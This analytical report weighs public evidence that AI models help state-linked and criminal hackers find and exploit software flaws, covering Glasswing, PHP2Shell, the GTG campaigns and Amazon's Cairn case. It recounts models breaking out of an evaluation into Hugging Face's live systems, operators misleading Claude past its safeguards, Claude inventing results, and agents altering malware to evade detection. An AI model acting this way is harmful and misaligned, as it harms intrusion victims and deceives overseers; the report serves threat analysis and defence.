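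The model's severity ratings look weaker in the larger sample. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model considered high or critical. They found 1,587 of them to be real, but only 1,094, or 62 per cent, to be that serious. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complains that Anthropic does not publish the measurements behind its ratings, and notes that some fixes came out before Anthropic had even reported the flaw. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which flaws attackers exploit.)

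The worst result comes from curl, a data-transfer program used on an enormous number of devices. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 of them by early November. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The result probably isn't typical, because researchers have examined curl more thoroughly than almost any other program and these reports came through a new service that leaves the checking to maintainers. But an intelligence service that wanted to attack curl would have gained very little from them.

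Garrity also doubts that attackers want these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited only two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers use few published flaws of any origin, and maintainers usually publish a flaw when they fix it, after which it starts to lose its value. An intelligence service would also try to keep its use of a flaw secret. AI-discovered flaws can evidently be useful to attackers, since one of the two exploited flaws, in a program for running news sites and newsletters called Ghost, let a stranger read the site's database.

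### Whether the model or the money made the difference

Some critics accept that the flaws are real but doubt that Mythos Preview is special. The security writer Bruce Schneier says it is simply untrue that the model finds flaws better than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing unfixed flaws would be irresponsible. It has published a cryptographic fingerprint of each report so that anyone can check later that the company didn't alter it. A fingerprint shows that a report existed on a certain date, but not that the flaw was real.

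Testing by the start-up AISLE supports Schneier's doubts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, cites AISLE's claim that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already narrowed the search to the right part of the program, so this doesn't prove that a small model would have found them alone. If small models can find these flaws, Anthropic's claim about its product is weaker but the threat is worse, because any state can run a small model privately.

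Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their average for 2025, and 262 per cent more in May. Spending is another possible explanation for this increase. Glasswing came with up to 100 million dollars of free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Anthropic reports that the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 flaws in Firefox to Mozilla, all of them real.

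The improvement in building exploits is much clearer. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Fewer false alarms are a substantial gain for a state, because few people can tell a real flaw from a convincing mistake.

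Like Anthropic, Google uses AI to find software flaws, with an agent called Big Sleep, and it uses its Gemini model to help fix them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group also has high confidence that criminals used an AI model, probably not Gemini, to find and exploit a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The exploit let an attacker who already had a password bypass the second login check. Google alerted the tool's maker, which may have prevented a planned mass attack. The group inferred that the criminals had used AI from the code's style, which included tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score.

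### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 two critical flaws became public in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The pair, named PHP2Shell, let a stranger take control of a server. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and that OpenAI credits frontier AI with finding them before attackers did.

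Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because the researchers thought nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team at Calif, a security company, used AI to help develop working exploits. By this account, people had already found at least part of the problem, and AI helped with the harder task of exploiting it.

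That distinction matters to intelligence services because a service with a capable model could go back through years of bugs that researchers dismissed as harmless, many of them in public records, and look for ones it could now exploit. It could do the same with flaws it has already collected, such as those in China's large reserve.

### The time between discovery and repair

A flaw remains useful to an attacker until the target installs the fix, which can be long after somebody discovers the flaw. The maintainers first have to confirm the flaw and write a fix. By convention, whoever found the flaw publishes the details 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after the fix comes out if that is sooner. Once the fix is out, attackers can study it to identify the flaw and attack organisations that have not installed it. Mythos Preview's results with known Linux flaws suggest that AI can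 help attackers do this faster.

AI has so far sped up discovery much more than repair. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, about one in eight. VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can move faster with their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing into a scheme with three levels of access, but repair was still the bottleneck.

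Anthropic holds a backlog of thousands of findings that maintainers have not fixed or do not yet know about. A state intelligence service that stole the list would not have to search for those flaws itself, and North Korea has stolen exploits from researchers before. A service could also find some of the same flaws by running an open-weight model.

The PHP case shows how quickly attacks and shutdowns can follow a leak. Calif had told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, about the flaws privately, but news of them leaked before the fix was ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that security companies' sensors recorded the first attempts to exploit them on 17 October. PHP's developers released emergency updates on 21 October. That day, government agencies, media organisations and others took their own websites offline until they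 could update. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organisations that limited access.

Attempts multiplied soon after the updates came out, and many servers were still running old versions of PHP. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). On the same day, Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) described another flaw, for which PHP's developers planned no emergency update. By the end of the month, Whittaker judged that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

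The decoys show that the exploits worked outside a laboratory, and the rest of the record suggests that a fast, well-publicised response can limit the damage. The record is less reassuring about espionage, because an intelligence service might use the same flaw on only five carefully chosen servers and erase its traces, while a criminal group that broke into a hundred thousand websites would be hard to miss. The service would have had at least four days to do this before any fix existed, and much longer on servers whose owners were slow to update. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

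### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In all these cases, people decided what to do with the flaw. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards, had found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Woodward and Rogoyski regard the incident as a human failure to contain the models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. They reject the claim, made in much of the press coverage, that the models had gone rogue. The models were following OpenAI's instruction to find complex paths through a computer system.

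The incident matters for the capability chain because models got from an unknown flaw to a real company's systems without a break between the steps. Nobody had set up Hugging Face as a target or planted a route into it. This is stronger evidence than Zero Energy that an unbroken chain is possible outside a test. It may not be a fluke, since the BBC reported in August that Meta had become the latest company to disclose that its AI had hacked another company.

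The incident doesn't show how often the same models would succeed if an intelligence service told them to break into a particular company, because OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. The service would also need them to stay in the company's systems unnoticed and take particular files, which is a different task from getting in.

### What a chosen target changes

Any flaw is useful to developers who are searching for them. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and a flaw in any of them added to its count. But an intelligence service that wants one shipping company's contracts needs a flaw in a program the company uses, in the version it has installed, and in a place an outsider can reach. The FreeBSD exploit, though powerful, works only on machines that share files over a network in a particular way.

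The service does have some choice, because a large organisation runs many programs and a flaw in one may be enough to get in. Suppose the company exposes 20 programs to the internet, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each. If the chances are independent, the service will find at least one such flaw about 64 per cent of the time. If the chance per program is 0.5 per cent, that figure falls to about 10 per cent. Anthropic's totals don't show which chance is closer to the truth, because they combine programs that nobody had examined closely with heavily audited ones, and flaws that give an attacker control with flaws that only cause a crash.

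Most of the flaws that outsiders can verify are in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Mythos Preview's work on closed-source browsers and operating systems suggests that a state could also search commercial software that it can buy. Neither reading public code nor searching purchased software helps with an application that exists only on the target's own servers.

Defenders who look for flaws don't need to hide, or to keep a flaw secret for months until the right moment to use it. Their results therefore don't show whether an AI-built exploit would get past a particular company's monitoring, or how long it would keep working before someone else found and fixed the flaw.

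## What AI companies report about state-linked users

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can read what users ask the models and what the models do in response. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI search these records for hackers, close the accounts they find and publish some of the cases. Unlike laboratory tests and developers' searches of their own software, these cases involve users who meant to break into someone else's computers.

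### What a developer can see

An AI company can see more of an attack when the hacker uses an agent than when they ask a chatbot for help. If a hacker asks a chatbot to explain a flaw, the company can read the question and the answer, but it can't see what the hacker does next. When an agent scans a network or opens a stolen database, the results usually come back to the model, so the company can read those too. That is probably how Anthropic could count break-ins at organisations whose networks it had no access to.

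An AI company can't see work that a group does by hand, with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model on the group's own computers. It may also never learn who received the stolen files. Anthropic monitors its Claude models for covert political influence campaigns too, but according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it loses sight of those campaigns once they go live and then relies on public reporting and other companies' data. The same presumably applies to an exploit that a hacker uses elsewhere.

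Anthropic also chose the published cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar users it missed. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the company's customers include American government agencies (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Misuse reports don't cover uses that the company permits, so they would leave out an American service that searched for flaws with its agreement. That may partly explain why the intelligence services behind the published cases are never American or British.

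### Reports from 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state hacking groups were using language models. One was Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) cites Microsoft's report that the unit used models to research satellite communications and radar imaging relevant to Ukraine's military, and to help write routine scripts for tasks such as handling files. Neither use involved finding or exploiting a software flaw.

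OpenAI's October 2025 report covered more openly malicious work. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, attackers had used OpenAI's models to prototype software for controlling hacked computers. OpenAI judged the results typical of malware of low to medium maturity.

Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported that in the last quarter of 2025, attackers used AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that government-backed groups also used AI to study publicly known flaws and to help with their work after a break-in. People still did the hacking in these accounts, but Anthropic had by then published a case in which an AI agent did most of it.

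### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and human investigators took over. For ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified organisations that the attackers had hit, and worked with the authorities. In Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.)

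The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and reported that the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

The operators built an agent framework that divided the work among several copies of Claude and kept records so an attack could continue over several days. They misrepresented the purpose of the work to the model. A person entered a target, and Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted.

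Anthropic reports that Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit, using it and exploring the breached system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on these steps. It reports that copying and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's.

Overall, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It's hard to tell what that figure measures, because the November report gives the human share as 10 to 20 per cent of total effort, while Graham described it to Congress as a share of the campaign's tasks. In the two timed examples, the operator's share of the working time could be from about 1 to 14 per cent.

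None of these percentages measures how much control people had. Anthropic estimated in a shorter announcement that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. They chose the target and decided whether to move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. An officer who makes those decisions still runs the operation, even if the work between them takes the officer only a few minutes.

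The announcement also misstated the attack's speed. It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error matters because the company treats the pace of the attack as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but ordinary scripts have long worked at that speed.

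The group used mostly open-source tools that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own programming mainly connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic does not say whether any of the flaws Claude found were zero-days in a product rather than mistakes in how one organisation had set up its systems. The campaign is therefore much better evidence that AI can run most of an operation than that AI found a new flaw for a state.

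Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Graham said made the operation less effective. Graham's preliminary estimate is that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. That is probably the best published figure for uplift in a state-sponsored operation, but it was published without a method and doesn't show how much of Claude's output was wrong.

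### Attribution and the missing evidence

The November report gave no grounds for attributing the campaign to China. A month later, Graham told Congress that Anthropic had technical evidence from the network the group used to disguise its connections. The targets also matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

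Working hours and holidays suggest where people live, but not who employs them. A contractor like iSoon might keep the same hours and choose the same targets. Anthropic's technical evidence could be much stronger, but the company has not published it. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

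Many security specialists objected that they could not check any of this, and one consultant quoted by The Stack summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' server addresses that other organisations can look for on their own networks. This one had none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not find out whether the same group had attacked them.

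The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier, with full technical evidence, about another group believed to have links to China. Volexity was highly confident that this group used language models, but it had to infer this from signs such as the group's nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had records of the AI use it described, but gave outsiders no way to confirm the intrusions.

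Graham testified that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This partly answers the objection, because some people outside the company had a chance to check the indicators. The public still can't, although in September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several later cases.

Some critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does have interests at stake, and Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced AI chips out of China. But the report is poor advertising in some respects, since Anthropic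 admits in it that its safeguards failed to stop the attackers, who operated for up to two weeks before detection, and that its model repeatedly invented results.

### How autonomous and how new

Experts also disagreed about what the campaign would mean if Anthropic's account were accurate. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* collected three views. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but found it frightening that the AI had largely organised them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but the autonomy was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought the campaign was a human-led operation with advanced automation, and that attackers could be similarly efficient using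 existing frameworks and scripts.

The company and its critics mostly agree that the attackers' methods weren't new. The researcher Kevin Beaumont observed that they weren't inventing anything, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. An intelligence service doesn't need new techniques to read an organisation's files, though. If it can attack 30 organisations at once with familiar methods, it will get into the ones that are slow to update their software.

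Mitrokotsa's doubt about autonomy was reasonable for the models of 2025. Even in March 2026, no public model could complete an attack on a simulated network, so a campaign in September 2025 would very likely have needed people to step in when it stalled. Some sceptics went further, arguing that AI agents could not perform multi-step tasks without human input. That argument no longer holds, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range. It is still unknown how much the operators of GTG-1002 had to help Claude.

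Murray suggests that Claude's invented results may explain the low success rate. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. It's unclear whether this is low for espionage against large companies and governments, because nobody has published the success rate of comparable campaigns without AI. Anthropic also interrupted the operation, so the group may have had less time than it planned.

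Another critic, a security researcher who goes by the Grugq, asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. Graham said they used the American model because it was the best available. A similar group might now run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers, so no AI company would have a record of the operation.

### The exploit research of GTG-10007

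In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that had set up agents to search for flaws and build exploits around the clock, including while its members were away. The members probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. This is the closest match to the threat model among the published cases, although Anthropic does not attribute it to a government.

The group concentrated on a major security product, a program that organisations install to detect intruders. It found several previously unknown flaws in the product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. In the same research, it developed working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's computers. An agent workflow that continuously searched such appliances found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

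Anthropic does not report that anyone outside the group checked the dozen possible zero-days, and its own search of open-source software shows how much checking can change a count. The dozen might include 11 real flaws, or only five if the share that proved real were as low as it was for the reports on curl.

The count is also hard to compare with the six to eighteen months that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave for one zero-day exploit, because much of that work comes after discovery. But the group's confirmed flaws and working exploits are further along in that process, and it produced them without the most capable models. Anthropic found that GTG-10007 and the other hackers in its September report had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no Mythos-class model. Mythos Preview was far better than an earlier Opus model at building exploits, so a group with access to it would probably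 get further.

GTG-10007 also targeted about fifty real organisations, in fields from education and retail to energy and finance, along with government agencies in several regions. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems, where it could have made changes. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

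The published evidence on GTG-10007 covers the capability chain up to a working exploit on a test copy, but does not prove that an AI-discovered zero-day worked in a live attack. Anthropic reports that the group tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations, but not that any attempt succeeded. The group did get hands-on access to some organisations, through its automated attacks or through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management pages. The evidence does not connect these break-ins to the new flaws.

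### Students, contractors or a state

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but does not say who, if anyone, directed it. Two of the operators were undergraduates in computing and communications engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin, though this does not implicate either company.

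Some of the group's work fits the interests of the Chinese state. It scanned the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Thirteen of its agents ran on a schedule, collecting public material such as American military publications. Anthropic judges that this material matched a state's intelligence priorities. But the group's members aimed their hands-on intrusions only at victims in China. Foreign intelligence services have little use for a Chinese shop's internal network, and the Chinese state has easier ways into it.

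Anthropic's account leaves a puzzle here, because the citizen records came from Southeast Asia. Perhaps the agents retrieved them without a person taking over.

On this evidence, the group is state-linked but not state-sponsored. The students may have worked for a contractor, hoped to sell what they found, or wanted to impress an employer. State sponsorship may matter less to the eventual victims when the students are in China than it would elsewhere, because a student's discovery could reach the Ministry of State Security through the companies that supply its database, even if no official had asked for it.

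Anthropic identifies two students among several operators, but press coverage simplified the case. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes two undergraduates who ran the whole exploit operation. On either account, the case suggests that a group with very modest credentials can now do research that governments used to buy from specialists.

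It also makes attribution harder. Anthropic warns that investigators can no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a sign that a state is behind it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a related argument from Google. If the companies are right, the quality of GTG-10007's exploits is poor evidence that a government was involved.

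### GTG-20006 and the Russian alternative

Another group in the September report, GTG-20006, looks much more like an intelligence service and relied much less on software flaws. Anthropic links it to Russian state espionage, without giving a confidence level, and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

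The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. (Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appear only in the group's plans and scans, although Otto writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20.) The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

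It got in mainly by phishing, sending deceptive messages that led people to give away access to their email accounts. Elsewhere it used stolen passwords, including at three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. AI registered web addresses for the phishing, sent the messages, watched for people who fell for them and helped organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person made each targeting decision, but some scheduled jobs collected data from victims' accounts with nobody involved.

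AI also helped the group avoid detection. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, altered it until they no longer did. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this reverses an old advantage of defenders, who could once slow an attacker down by publishing a way to recognise its tools. The company does not report how long the altered malware stayed hidden on victims' computers.

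The group did find flaws in how some camera-streaming services checked who was allowed to see what, and used them to watch people's live cameras. The invented shipping company lost its files through the same kind of flaw. Anthropic does not say whether a person or the model found the flaws in the camera services. The group also had a set of exploits for iPhones, but Anthropic does not report that AI discovered the flaws they used.

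Outside evidence supports this case better than it does either of the Chinese ones. Microsoft independently reported in July 2026 on the method the group used against hotel guests. Anthropic's report includes indicators of compromise for GTG-20006 but none for GTG-10007.

The group with the clearest connection to an intelligence service used AI to speed up phishing, while the most ambitious search for new flaws came from a group that included students. This fits poorly with the expectation that states use AI mainly to find zero-days. An experienced service may see no reason to use up a zero-day when a deceptive email will work. It may also research flaws where Anthropic can't see it.

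### New flaws and familiar techniques

Anthropic writes that no operation in its September report depended on "some entirely novel technique" that defenders had never seen. The same report describes several previously unknown flaws, which seems to contradict this.

A flaw is a mistake in one program, and a technique is a general way of taking advantage of mistakes, so an attacker can use a familiar technique on a previously unknown flaw. GTG-10007 knew of new flaws, but Anthropic doesn't report that the group's successful break-ins depended on them.

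The remark fits another case in the September report less well. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist with no reported connection to a state attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist broke in mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. Claude helped to develop and debug the exploit, which worked against at least four victims' sites. Anthropic does not say that Claude found the flaw, but this is the report's clearest example of AI helping to turn an unknown flaw into real break-ins.

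The remark about techniques may reassure defenders somewhat, since familiar defences still apply, but it is less reassuring about zero-days, which have no fix to install.

Anthropic thinks that many commentators worry too much about AI-built exploits, and that the greater risk is AI making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper. Its cases support that view for 2026. But they are weak evidence about exploits that a service builds on its own computers and saves for a valuable target, because neither the exploits nor their use would appear in Anthropic's records.

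### Google on UNC2814 and APT45

Google can see more of an operation than Anthropic can because it combines records from its Gemini models with the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that groups associated with China and North Korea had shown particular interest in using AI to research software flaws.

One group, UNC2814, which Google associates with China, used Gemini to help examine software for devices such as TP-Link routers. It also looked at programs that use a protocol for transferring files between organisations. Google describes the group's questions and the products that interested it, but reports no victims and no new flaw that Gemini found for the group.

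APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests asking AI to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google concludes that this gives the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. This is real uplift, but the flaws were already public, and Google does not link any particular break-in to the work.

Both cases are good evidence of what the groups wanted. A record of requests can show that an intelligence service is trying to use AI to find software flaws, but showing that it succeeded requires a confirmed exploit, and showing that anyone used the exploit requires evidence from a victim. The only zero-day in the May report that Google ties to AI came from criminals.

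In another case in that report, a suspected China-linked group used publicly available agent frameworks against live targets, including a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. With little human supervision, the agents mapped the targets' systems, chose which tools to use next and checked for flaws. Google describes this search in some detail but does not report a successful intrusion.

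By November, Google was describing attacks that went further. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one agent framework, without human input, exploited flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. *Google* (Mancini, 2026) quotes a statement from the company describing agent frameworks that continuously study software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs and build an attack on it. In the statement, Google blames "bad actors" and names no government.

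Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that these attacks exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, but use no groundbreaking methods. That speed and scale would suit a group like APT45, which was already working through thousands of known flaws. They would help a service attack the shipping company only until the company installed the update, which may take months.

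## Evidence from attackers' exposed servers and from victims

An AI company can follow a hacker only while the hacker is using its model. Investigators who find the hacker's server or examine a victim's network can often follow the rest of the operation, including the parts that failed.

AI tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini keep logs of prompts on the computers where people use them. Cisco Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, has collected many of these logs from hackers' machines. Some of the hackers used AI to write malware, and others used it to run larger criminal campaigns. Many used it to look for vulnerabilities, in some cases to earn the rewards that software companies pay for reporting them.

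In a case Amazon disclosed in February 2026, Russian-speaking criminals used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security. Each AI company probably saw only part of the campaign. Amazon could also describe where the campaign failed. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the criminals moved on when they met better defences and, once inside a network, mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks.

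Security companies also set up decoy servers for attackers to find. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source agent framework. Moses writes that the requests contained the agents' working memory from real criminal campaigns. Decoys are less useful for identifying an attacker. One recorded an early attempt to exploit the PHP flaws, but Amazon could trace the attempt only to a commercial anonymising network.

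This evidence over-represents careless attackers, because an intelligence service that password-protects its server is much less likely to appear in it. A hacker's own records can also be wrong. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude reported passwords that did not work, so an agent's claim to have broken in needs confirmation from the victim, the software's maker or the recorded output of its tools.

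### The Cairn campaign

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's analysts found a server on the open internet that was running Cairn without a password. Cairn is a free framework for AI agents, originally built for defenders. It takes a starting point and a goal in plain language, then coordinates several agents to reach the goal. Anyone who opened the control panel could read the operator's instructions, the agents' settings and a history of the agents' actions.

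The operator had supplied the internet addresses of universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and variations of one goal, which was to gain enough access to run commands on a machine. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, quotes Moses saying that the agents then "planned, executed, and adjusted their approach" without the operator choosing each step.

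The activity began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. It ended at about the time Amazon found the server, so the operator may have intended a longer campaign.

### Where the agents failed

The agents spent far longer on attacks that failed than on the one that worked. At one university, they worked for about 16 hours and took 148 actions against a database that was open to the internet, but did not get control of it. In one of those actions, they tried to exploit Log4Shell, the severe flaw in Log4j that Alibaba had found in 2021.

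Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026) describes another failed attack, on a university's graphics-processor server and other machines on the same network. The agents collected about 80 real usernames from public sources such as staff directories and academic papers. Over more than six hours, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, and none worked.

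That is about 375 guesses per username. Locking accounts after a few wrong guesses would have made the attempt pointless, and counting failed logins should have raised an alarm. In March, the NCSC had found AI models similarly noisy on simulated networks.

Moses emphasises that the agents ran for 16 hours "without breaks, sleep, or working-hour constraints". Those 16 hours appear to be the failed attack on the database. The agents averaged one action every six and a half minutes, which a person could match for a while, so their advantage there was endurance rather than speed. Running for that long has little drawback for an attacker working on a private copy of a program, but on someone else's live system it gives the defenders more time to notice the attack.

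These results are much weaker than those of the best models on AISI's ranges, where GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in all 12 attempts. The operator may have been using a weaker model, and the testers had switched off Astra's safeguards. A real university's network may also have no usable route from the address an operator supplies, whereas AISI knew its range had one after a model beat it.

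### The flaw in MONAI Label

The successful attack was on a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program that research teams use to label medical scans and train AI models on them. About 11 minutes after the agents started to map how the program handles requests, they were writing files to the server through an unpublished flaw.

The 11 minutes in the headline of Constantin (2026), *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, is the time the agents took to find the flaw, not to take over the server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that they used the same flaw to gain full control of one university's server in a later, separate session. They might not have gained the same control of another MONAI Label server, because that depends on how its owner has set it up.

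Eleven minutes is far less than the six to eighteen months that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave for a zero-day exploit, but the interviewees were talking about widely used products with several layers of defence. MONAI Label is a specialist research tool whose newest release dates from 2024, and by default it does not require users to log in. The flaw's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 reflects how much damage an attacker could do with it and how easily, not how hard it was to find.

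But many organisations run software like this, and a spy needs only one way in. If the shipping company's file-sharing application were as poorly protected as MONAI Label, agents might get through it before anyone had looked at the first alert. They might fail even after a full night of attempts if it were as resistant as the university's database.

The agents also searched for the flaw, tested it and used it in a single run on the university's live server, without first perfecting an exploit on a private copy. A service could try the same approach on an application that runs only on the target's servers and that the service cannot buy or download. The attack on MONAI Label is only weak evidence that this would work, because MONAI Label's code is public and may have been in the underlying model's training data.

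### How good the evidence is

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day. It found no earlier fix, warning or mention of the flaw in the project's records or in public vulnerability databases. This shows that the flaw was not public, though others may have known about it privately. The program's maintainers later confirmed that the flaw was real.

Amazon's evidence that AI found the flaw is unusually direct, because its analysts could read both the operator's instructions and the agents' work, and so could see that the agents chose their own methods. This is probably the best public evidence that an attacker's agents have found an unknown flaw and used it on a live target in one operation. The published evidence on GTG-10007 goes only as far as flaws and exploits that the group confirmed in its own laboratory.

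Outsiders can check the flaw more easily than the break-in. Amazon has not named the universities or their country. The universities were not customers of its cloud business, so Amazon worked with a government partner to notify them, and its account of what happened on their networks presumably relies heavily on the attacker's records. Those records support the claim that the attacker controlled a server. Press accounts do not report that the attacker stole any data.

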